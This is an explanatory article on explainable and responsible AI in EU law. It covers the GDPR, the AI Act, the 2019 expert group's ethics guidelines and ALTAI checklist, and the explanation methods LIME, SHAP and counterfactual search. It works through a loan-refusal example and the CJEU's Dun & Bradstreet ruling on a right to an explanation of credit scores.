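# Explainable AI and responsible AI in EU policy: what the terms demand and how they are put into practice

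## What explainability and responsibility mean, and how explanation methods work

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Responsible AI is a wider policy idea, under which identifiable people or organisations must prevent harm from AI, account for its use and answer for the results. The European Union has written parts of both into law, mainly in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. The practical reason, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance when applying for a job or public benefits.

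Computer scientists and lawyers tend to mean different things by "explanation". In computer science, the word usually refers to the output of an explanation method, a technique for describing how a model behaves. In law, an explanation is something one party owes another so that the recipient can understand a decision and, if there are grounds, challenge it.

### What five people want from one explanation

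Suppose that a bank's scoring model gives a loan applicant 40 points. The bank requires 60, so it refuses her.

The applicant has the most at stake. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that an explanation could help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan knows what to work on, but may still not know whether the bank had the right to refuse her.

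The clerk who handles the file has to decide how far to rely on the score, so he needs to know what the model leaves out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, does not factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges have to do that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. *Recital 72* of the AI Act addresses the same problem by calling for high-risk systems to be designed so that the organisations using them can understand how they work.

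Developers want explanations that help them find faults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that use machine learning, found that engineers were the most common users of explanations. The engineers used explanations mainly to check models before release, and end users seldom saw any. The study is old for this field, but *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites later research with banks that had similar findings.

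A regulator will care less about this applicant than about how the model behaves across all customers and the records of who tested it and how. If the case reaches court, the judge has to decide about this applicant and will want to know whether the bank refused her for lawful reasons. One document will rarely serve all five. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality regulators and auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

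The AI Act has its own names for some of these people, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) finds that these categories broadly match the groups XAI researchers use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, in this case the bank. The affected person is the applicant.

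### Explainability, interpretability, transparency and justification

Explainability is the capacity of a system and its operator to account for an output in terms its recipient can understand and use, so it depends on the audience. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question, spoken or unspoken, that helps its audience understand the matter. They add that the law does not always require an answer tailored to the individual, and one suited to the average customer may be enough. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, and the two can differ sharply. For example, income may carry half the weight across all of a bank's customers, while credit history decides a particular case.

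Interpretability is a property of the model. A suitably trained person can follow how an interpretable model works without a second method to explain it. Górski's example is logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns figures such as age, income and debts into a probability. A bank's model can be interpretable because an analyst can read it, even though most borrowers cannot.

Transparency is the wider duty to disclose that AI is in use, what it does, how its makers built it and what its limits are. Recital 27 of the AI Act lists explainability as one part of transparency.

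A justification gives reasons showing that a decision was permissible and correct, rather than an account of how it came about. Górski argues that this is what a consumer needs. Litigants expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to describe his mental processes, and Górski thinks a bank should justify a refusal in the same way. However, someone writing reasons afterwards can find good ones for a bad decision. Górski concedes that biases and intuition may shape a judge's ruling even when its stated grounds are purely legal. An applicant who suspects discrimination would therefore want some evidence of what the model did as well as the bank's reasons.

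### The legal texts and their force

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, including some automated decisions about people, and entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act governs AI systems. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which it identifies through a list of uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and through the product laws in Annex I. Both are regulations, which bind directly in every member state. A directive, such as the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, binds member states to a result but lets them write the national rules to achieve it. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. They are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide. Guidelines are advisory. Smuha's *Introductory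 Note to Regulation 2024/1689* observes that regulators elsewhere have mostly published ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

The GDPR expressly mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, and Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right of that kind. The Court of Justice has since superseded that reading in a ruling on credit scores.

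### Three senses of responsibility

When a policy document says that someone must be responsible for an AI system, it may mean any of three things.

Responsibility may mean a duty to prevent harm before it occurs. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems impose this kind of duty. As Sovrano and colleagues describe, explanation is part of these rules because providers must document a system's design and logic and give deployers instructions for interpreting its output and overseeing its use. These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

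Responsibility may also mean a duty to account for one's conduct to an authority or to the person affected. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order the operators it supervises to provide access to their systems and explanations about them. Operators who supply misleading information face fines. An operator can fully meet this duty even if the system it ran was harmful.

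The last sense is liability for damage, the obligation to compensate someone. Under the same amendment, the fines the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget, so a borrower who lost a house because of a faulty score would receive none of the money. To get compensation, she would have to bring a separate legal claim and prove fault or a defect and a link to her loss, usually without access to the system. The Commission proposed a directive to ease such claims but later withdrew it.

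### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search work

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Its user needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. The procedure runs as follows:

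1. Describe the case in terms a person can read. For a text, this may be a list of the words present.
2. Generate many altered versions, for instance by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each version and record the output.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum, limited to a handful of factors, to the model's outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

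$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, π<sub>x</sub> the closeness weighting around the case *x*, 𝓛 the mismatch between *f* and *g* in that neighbourhood, and Ω the complexity of *g*.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The example is a good demonstration of how LIME can help a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. LIME also generates the altered versions of the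 case at random, so repeated runs can give different explanations.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, also produces an attribution, meaning an explanation that gives each input a share of the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the person. SHAP then divides the gap between that value and the actual output among the inputs. The trouble is that what an input adds may depend on which others are already in place. Lundberg and Lee borrow a solution from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Take every possible order of introducing the inputs, note what each input adds at its turn, and average:

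$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

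Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive attributions, only this division has three properties together. The shares and the base value add up exactly to the model's output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input whose contribution grows when the model changes never gets a smaller share. This proof is often a reason for preferring SHAP to LIME, which is also additive but sets its weights by rule of thumb. An attribution with these properties may still not be what a refused applicant needs. Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation, since twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software estimates them, often assuming that the inputs are independent.

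A counterfactual explanation drops the idea of shares. It states what would have had to differ in the input for the result to change. The example that Wachter and colleagues use is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

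The first term penalises any gap between the model's output and the desired result *y′*. The second measures how far *x′* is from the real person *x*. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to *y′*.

The result depends heavily on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results, because this favours changing few variables. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their first search for counterfactuals returned fractional and even negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only valid values, the counterfactuals for the black students in their examples changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's treatment of those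 students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it identifies only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

A correct counterfactual may also be useless as advice. Górski imagines telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. She cannot change her age, though she might be able to cancel a credit card.

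### Interpretable models and black boxes explained afterwards

LIME and SHAP leave the original model unchanged and build a simpler explanation of it. Rudin objects to explaining black boxes this way for high-stakes decisions. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret. A simplified explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

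Her more serious point is that an explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still misdescribe how the model calculated it. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so an explanation model could reproduce many of its predictions with a rule based on race, even though the original model never used race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation serves as the explanation.

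The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin denies that this holds for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most one per cent on a fixed dataset. A three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Her argument looks strong for credit files, which are largely structured data, but weaker for images, where she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define. It also doesn't solve the problem of secrecy, because a company that sells predictions has little reason to sell a formula its customers could copy by hand.

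### The refusal worked through

Let the bank's model be

Score = 20 + 10*I* + 10*A* + 20*N* + 20·*I*·*A*

where *I* is 1 if the applicant has a sufficient income, *A* is 1 if she has lived at her address for a long time, and *N* is 1 if she has no past default. Each is otherwise 0. The last term adds 20 points only when income and address are both in order. The applicant has no past default but fails on the other two, so she scores 40. With a clean record, the possible scores are these:

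| | Recent address | Long-held address |
|---|---|---|
| **Insufficient income** | 40 | 50 |
| **Sufficient income** | 50 | 80 |

To attribute the refusal, we compare her with a reference applicant who meets all three conditions and scores 80, which is 40 points higher. (SHAP normally averages over many people, but using one keeps the arithmetic short.) Removing the sufficient income first lowers the score by 30 points, to 50, and then removing the long-held address lowers it by 10, to 40. In the opposite order, address accounts for 30 points and income for 10. Averaged over the two orders, the contribution is −20 for each, and 0 for the clean record, which both applicants share.

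These values are exact but easy to misread. A sufficient income alone would raise the applicant's score from 40 to 50, although "income: −20" may lead her to expect 60, which is enough. A long-held address alone would also raise it to 50. Changing both would add 20 points more than the two separate gains combined, and the Shapley formula splits those 20 points evenly between the factors. The values also depend on the reference. Compared with someone who has a sufficient income and a recent address, and who scores 50, the applicant's income receives −10 and her address 0.

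LIME gives yet another answer, which depends on the neighbourhood the analyst chooses. If the analyst gives almost no weight to anything beyond the nearest neighbours, LIME attributes about 10 points to each factor. If the analyst weights all four cells of the table equally, it attributes 20. Each result is a correct fit to the chosen neighbourhood.

A counterfactual search is better at showing what to change. Of the seven other combinations of the three conditions, only two reach 60. The nearer one changes income and address. The other also adds a past default and scores exactly 60. The applicant would correctly learn that she needs both a sufficient income and a long-held address, although the second may take her years. She could have learned the same from the formula itself, had the bank shown it to her with a line or two of explanation.

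Neither the attribution nor the counterfactual shows whether address is a fair criterion. Someone who moves often for work loses points under this model no matter how reliably he pays his debts. To defend the rule, the bank would have to show that length of residence predicts repayment and that the law allows the bank to use it. The Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A judge would have to decide, on evidence from outside the model, whether three years at one address is such a circumstance.

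## The expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019 and their checklist

Much of the EU's vocabulary for explainable and responsible AI comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which have no legal force. The European Commission set up the group in June 2018, almost three years before it proposed the AI Act, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Smuha, who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation that December and published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

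Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group left the first component to existing law and wrote about the other two. It named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements for anyone who builds or uses an AI system:

1. human agency and oversight, so that people can decide for themselves and step in
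2. technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack
3. privacy and sound management of data
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability

Explainability belongs to the fourth requirement, together with traceability and open communication about a system's limits.

### Where explicability came from

The group took the principle of explicability from a paper published a few months before the guidelines. The paper's lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the group. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of AI principles, including those of a House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE, and counted 47 principles. Most fitted under four headings long used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding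 harm), autonomy and justice. None of these headings covered a concern found in all six sets, that only experts, if anyone, can understand how AI works.

Floridi and colleagues therefore added explicability, which combines intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") with accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"). They argue that the other four principles depend on both. People must understand what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm. A person who hands a decision to a machine needs to know how it would act in her place. And people need some idea of why an unjust result came about to hold an organisation to account for it. Floridi and colleagues wanted individuals to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached its decision, as well as procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court and a way to get redress,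 possibly through an AI ombudsperson.

The expert group's draft kept all five principles. The final version omits beneficence and keeps explicability, but it separates explanation from accountability, which Floridi and colleagues had combined under explicability. The group linked explicability to transparency and made accountability a separate requirement, linked to fairness. This makes it easier for a company to have its data scientists explain a system and its lawyers answer for it, even though neither department can do the other's job.

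The philosopher Robbins, writing in 2019, criticises the principle. He notes that so many ethicists, companies and policymakers rarely agree on anything, but argues that this agreement is misplaced. In his view, a decision needs an explanation when its consequences are serious, whether or not a machine took part in it. He also argues that if we already know which reasons would make a loan refusal acceptable, we could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This is persuasive for lending, where a lender can list the legitimate grounds in advance, but less so for reading medical scans, where a doctor may be able to check a finding without being able to list beforehand every sign that would support it.

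Cheon (2025) finds that even supporters of the explicability principle disagree on whether it is a strict requirement or a recommendation, whether it serves trust or autonomy, and who should receive the explanation. Cheon would treat it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. On this view, explicability gives the people who receive decisions good grounds for trusting those decisions, and it strengthens the autonomy of the people who make them.

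### When nobody can explain the output

The group accepted that it is not always possible to say why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For such "black box" models, it asked instead for traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Traceability requires records of the data, the model and the output, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Auditability means an assessor can examine the system. The group allowed these substitutes only where the system as a whole respects fundamental rights, and it expected more explainability where a wrong output could do more harm.

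None of these substitutes for an explanation gives a person the reason for a decision. With perfect records, a bank could prove which version of its model gave a loan applicant 40 points, and on what date. An auditor could find that the model misjudges six borrowers in a hundred. The applicant would then have better grounds for trusting or distrusting the bank, but she still would not know why it refused her.

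The group also let developers decide when a model cannot be explained. It wrote that explainability and accuracy may trade off against each other, but Rudin disputes this for the kind of data a bank holds. The trial version of the group's checklist, in the third chapter of the 2019 guidelines, included a question on whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model for the job. None of the explainability questions in the final version covers this. Dropping the question was a loss, because it was the only one that might have led a company to avoid a black-box model.

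### The checklist applied to a recruitment tool

The group revised the checklist after a pilot and fifty in-depth interviews with companies, and the final version is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's page on the list. An organisation answers the questions itself, ideally with a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. It may skip questions that do not fit its case and add others.

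Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for ten jobs. An AI tool scores every CV, and a recruiter reads the 40 with the highest scores. In ALTAI's terms, the recruiter is a "user" and the applicants are "subjects", people the system affects.

Under explainability, the group asks: "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The retailer shows its recruiter a SHAP chart beside each score, so it answers yes. The 360 applicants whose CVs nobody read get a standard email, but the answer is still truthful because the question covers only users. Yet the group wrote in its introduction to the question that people affected directly or indirectly must, as far as possible, receive an explanation they understand, so that they can contest the decision. Elsewhere in the list, it asks whether "end-users or other subjects" know that an outcome came from an algorithm. A retailer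 could therefore answer yes throughout by telling applicants that an algorithm had ranked them, without explaining their rankings to them.

The only other question on explainability is whether the organisation continuously surveys users about their understanding. If the retailer sent its 20 recruiters a form each month and 18 replied that they understood the scores, their replies would be evidence of their confidence. To measure their understanding, the retailer could show them pairs of CVs and ask which one the tool would rank higher. If they were right half the time, they would be doing no better than guessing.

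On accountability, the group asks, "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" A retailer could answer yes if its contract with the supplier allowed such audits, even if none ever took place. The answer would still be yes if an audit found that the tool shortlisted men twice as often as equally qualified women. A separate part of the checklist covers testing for bias, and a retailer that took those questions seriously would probably discover the problem before any auditor did.

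A "yes" answer shows, at most, that the organisation has a procedure. It is little evidence of how well the procedure works, and an outsider has only the organisation's word for it. The group knew this and declined to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The list is most useful to a team that is willing to answer "no". A completed list gives a rejected applicant or a court only weak evidence, and the AI Act's binding duties for recruitment tools will require documents that an authority can check.

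### Trustworthy, responsible, ethical, human-centric

EU documents use several labels for the kind of AI they favour. "Ethical" is strictly one of the three components of "trustworthy", although many writers treat the two as equivalent. "Human-centric" refers to the purpose of AI, which is to serve people. "Responsible" is the only label that directly implies that a person or an organisation is answerable, since a machine cannot bear responsibility.

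The expert group seldom used "responsible" in this demanding sense. In ALTAI it refers to "responsible competitiveness" and to responsible innovation, which both describe an economy more than a duty. Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki (2021), in *Towards ecosystems for responsible AI*, examined how the two ideas fit together. They selected statements about AI and its future from five strategy documents that the Commission published between 2018 and 2020, including the guidelines. They separated beliefs about how things are or will be from judgements about how they ought to be, and also sorted the statements by whether they concerned AI in society, political agendas or networks of organisations. They then condensed each group into themes.

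Four themes stood out: trust as the foundation of responsible AI, ethics and competitiveness as complementary, a distinctively European approach based on values, and Europe as a global leader. Explainability appears under the first, as one of several things that foster trust, alongside clear regulation and outside audits. Trust matters because it gets businesses and citizens to use AI. By this reasoning, an explanation succeeds when people adopt the technology, and one that led an applicant to rightly distrust a bank's model would count as a setback. Minkkinen and colleagues mention a related worry, that the promise of a "win-win" between ethics and business may hide conflicts of interest. Their method shows how the ideas are connected but not how common each one is. "Responsible AI" is also largely the researchers' own name for the subject, and none of the five documents has it in the title.

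For *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani wrote a program to search EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents, for 15 phrases such as "Trustworthy AI" and "Explainable AI" between January 2018 and 9 April 2025. They retrieved more than 500 documents. "Trustworthy AI" appeared most often, in 149 documents. "Human-centric AI" appeared in 65, "AI Regulation" in 60 and "Ethical AI" in 53. "Responsible AI" appeared throughout the period, while "Explainable AI" was concentrated around 2020 to 2022 and then levelled off or declined.

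EU legislators mostly used the words "explanation", "explicability" and "transparency", which a search for "Explainable AI" misses, so the results for that term do not show that the EU lost interest in explanations. The AI Act contains a right to an explanation. Deoda and Natani report that 71 per cent of the "Trustworthy AI" documents date from 2020 to 2024, which they read as a sign of concentration. But those five years make up 69 per cent of the period they searched, so an even spread would have produced almost the same figure. In their comparison of preparatory and "binding" documents, only 15 to 20 per cent of the "Trustworthy AI" documents count as binding. That class includes proposals and parliamentary resolutions, so the share in actual law is, if anything, lower.

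In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) examined whether policymakers understood what explanation methods can do. They identified the main themes in official communications, reports, regulations and technical standards published in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom from 2018 onwards, then compared these with research on explainability to find the gaps. They judged the expert group's guidelines comparatively favourably. The group distinguished explaining a single output from explaining a system's purpose and design, and it recognised that a layperson and a regulator need different explanations. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, by contrast, barely mentioned explainability.

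Nannini and colleagues found that policymakers in all three jurisdictions had a coarse notion of explanation and treated it mainly as a tool for managing risk. The documents gave little guidance on what counts as a valid explanation, whether an organisation could feasibly produce one, or whether its readers could use it. This leaves so much to the provider's discretion that a company could pick the method that makes its model look best and still comply. The review predates the final AI Act. It also excluded passages in which people have to justify business conduct to one another, so its findings concern explanations of a system's behaviour and have little bearing on the justification that Górski thinks a refused borrower needs.

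### Ethics washing and the road to the AI Act

The sharpest criticism of the guidelines came from a member of the group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called them lukewarm and deliberately vague in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. By his count, four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and far more came from industry. He and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to the term, and the final text uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning that companies cultivate ethical debate to delay effective regulation. He still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

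He also rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had already objected to it during the consultation, in a comment titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. Costa (2024), in *Building on the EU’s unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discusses the wider problem that "ethics" has two meanings in EU politics. It is both a branch of philosophy and a soft instrument of regulation that prepares the way for laws. Costa warns that ethical commitments may lose their effect if they remain mostly non-binding.

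Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?* offers some evidence for Metzinger's suspicion. It compares how the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023, in both wording and meaning. The three largely agreed while the rules were voluntary, but their differences became apparent once the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. Evers concludes that all three valued ethics chiefly as a means to something else, such as economic growth. Companies that welcome a principle and then resist the corresponding law are doing roughly what Metzinger described, though two companies are a small sample and Evers does not claim that the proposal alone caused the change.

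The drafting record partly supports the usual reply that the guidelines led to the AI Act and so cannot have been a substitute for it. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines. Several of the guidelines' seven requirements have recognisable successors in the Act, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, but societal and environmental well-being has no comparable place among the duties for high-risk systems.

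In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to insert an article, 4a, that would have required everyone who develops or uses an AI system to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. These were the expert group's requirements without accountability, and they would have applied to systems outside the high-risk category too. The article was dropped in negotiations with the member states. Its text moved, with small changes, to recital 27, which describes the principles as non-binding. The recital defines transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". Under the recital, as Costa quotes it, the principles should inform the design and use of AI models "when possible". The recital restores accountability as a seventh principle but defines only the other six.

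Recital 27 is therefore poor evidence that the guidelines became law. It records that the legislators considered giving the principles some binding force and decided against it. The articles are better evidence, including those that deal with Metzinger's red lines. The Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. It does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, because it exempts military systems. AI that people cannot understand remains legal. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must meet transparency and human oversight duties, but for recruitment tools and credit scores these begin in December 2027, more than eight years after the group published its guidelines. The charge that ethics took the place of law has not held up, but the charge that it delayed binding rules is harder to dismiss, although the guidelines account for only two of those years and the legislators for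 most of the rest.

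## The Dun & Bradstreet case: explaining a credit score under data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court documents. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked D&B about her score, the company sent her one that showed very good credit standing, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

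Unlike the expert group's voluntary guidelines, the GDPR could help CK. The Austrian data protection authority used it to order D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, claiming a trade secret, and lost in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. That ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, turned down her application to enforce the ruling because it thought D&B had already told her enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B had to tell her and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the GDPR. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court's ruling.

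### The GDPR's provisions and the dispute over them

The GDPR uses the term "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and "data subject" for the person the data describe. Article 13 sets out what a controller must tell people unprompted when it collects data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data it obtains elsewhere. Article 15 lets people request information themselves. All three articles require a controller that makes automated decisions to disclose this, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences the person should expect.

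Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation; only recital 71, which is not binding, includes one in its list of safeguards.

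Scholars argued over this gap in 2017. Goodman and Flaxman had written that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that no such right existed, because the legislators had mentioned an explanation only in the recital, not in the article. They also pointed out that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require a controller to provide the information before it makes any decision. They concluded that the words refer only to how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, and that she needs to understand a decision to contest it.

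Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had a strong argument about Article 22. Their reading of Article 15 was weaker, because people can ask for access after a decision, when there is a result to explain. The distinction between explaining a model and explaining one of its decisions also makes little difference when the model is simple, since anyone who knows the formula that gave the loan applicant 40 points, and knows her data, can explain her score.

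In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) cited all three papers. An Advocate General advises the CJEU before it rules, but the judges are free to disagree. He concluded that "meaningful information" must be "understood functionally", citing Selbst and Powles. The judges also started from what a person needs to contest a decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

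CK's claim depended on whether D&B had made an automated decision about her. D&B had only calculated a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. In December 2022 the CJEU suspended her case until it had ruled on a similar question in a German case.

A woman known as OQ had asked the credit agency SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase some of it, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order this. Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, explains that SCHUFA and the bank could each claim not to have made a solely automated decision. SCHUFA's algorithm produced the score, but SCHUFA did not grant or refuse credit. The bank relied heavily on the score, but one of its employees took the final decision. The CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that the score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to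 establish, implement or terminate a contract. If the score had been treated as mere preparation, the requirements of Article 22 would not have applied to it, despite its effect on the person.

Until then, according to Noguera, companies had assumed that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human took the last step. The ruling removes that protection where the human nearly always follows the score. In OQ's case, the bank almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. The CJEU gave no threshold. If a lender's staff approve three in ten applicants with low scores, it is hard to say whether they still draw strongly on the score, and a refused applicant cannot know how often they depart from it. (A borrower may also have a separate right to an explanation under consumer credit law.) In CK's case, Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, think it likely that the phone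 operator had set a minimum score and automatically turned away anyone below it.

### What the court's expert wanted D&B to disclose

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

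The last item covers rules such as giving the same points to everyone aged 25 to 34. With a list like this, the loan applicant could recalculate her 40 points. She might also find that a "long-held" address meant at least three years, and that the bank had recorded the wrong date for her last move.

CK still could not tell whether this formula had really produced her score, because it is easy to invent one that yields a single known score. The expert therefore also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert's report called for at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised. An invented formula would be unlikely to fit all of them. But the list would also have shown CK financial information about these people, who have data protection rights too.

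### How the CJEU read "meaningful information"

The CJEU began by comparing the language versions of Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese texts emphasise that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can refer both to how understandable the information is and to its value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, noting that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller automatically uses personal data to obtain a result.

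Article 12 also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The CJEU reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision and put their point of view on it, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

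In practice, this settled the 2017 dispute. The reference to the result matters because Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had already accepted a duty to describe the system in general. The judges drew on recital 71 but found the right in Article 15, which is binding.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a controller cannot meet its duty merely by communicating a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A model's complexity also does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The ruling does not ban formulas, so a letter that set out the short formula behind the loan applicant's score, with a few lines of explanation, would probably comply.

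The CJEU suggested that a controller could explain a credit score by telling the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that she needed both a sufficient income and a long-held address. But the CJEU said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible, and transparency and intelligibility are requirements of form. The CJEU also required that the person be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

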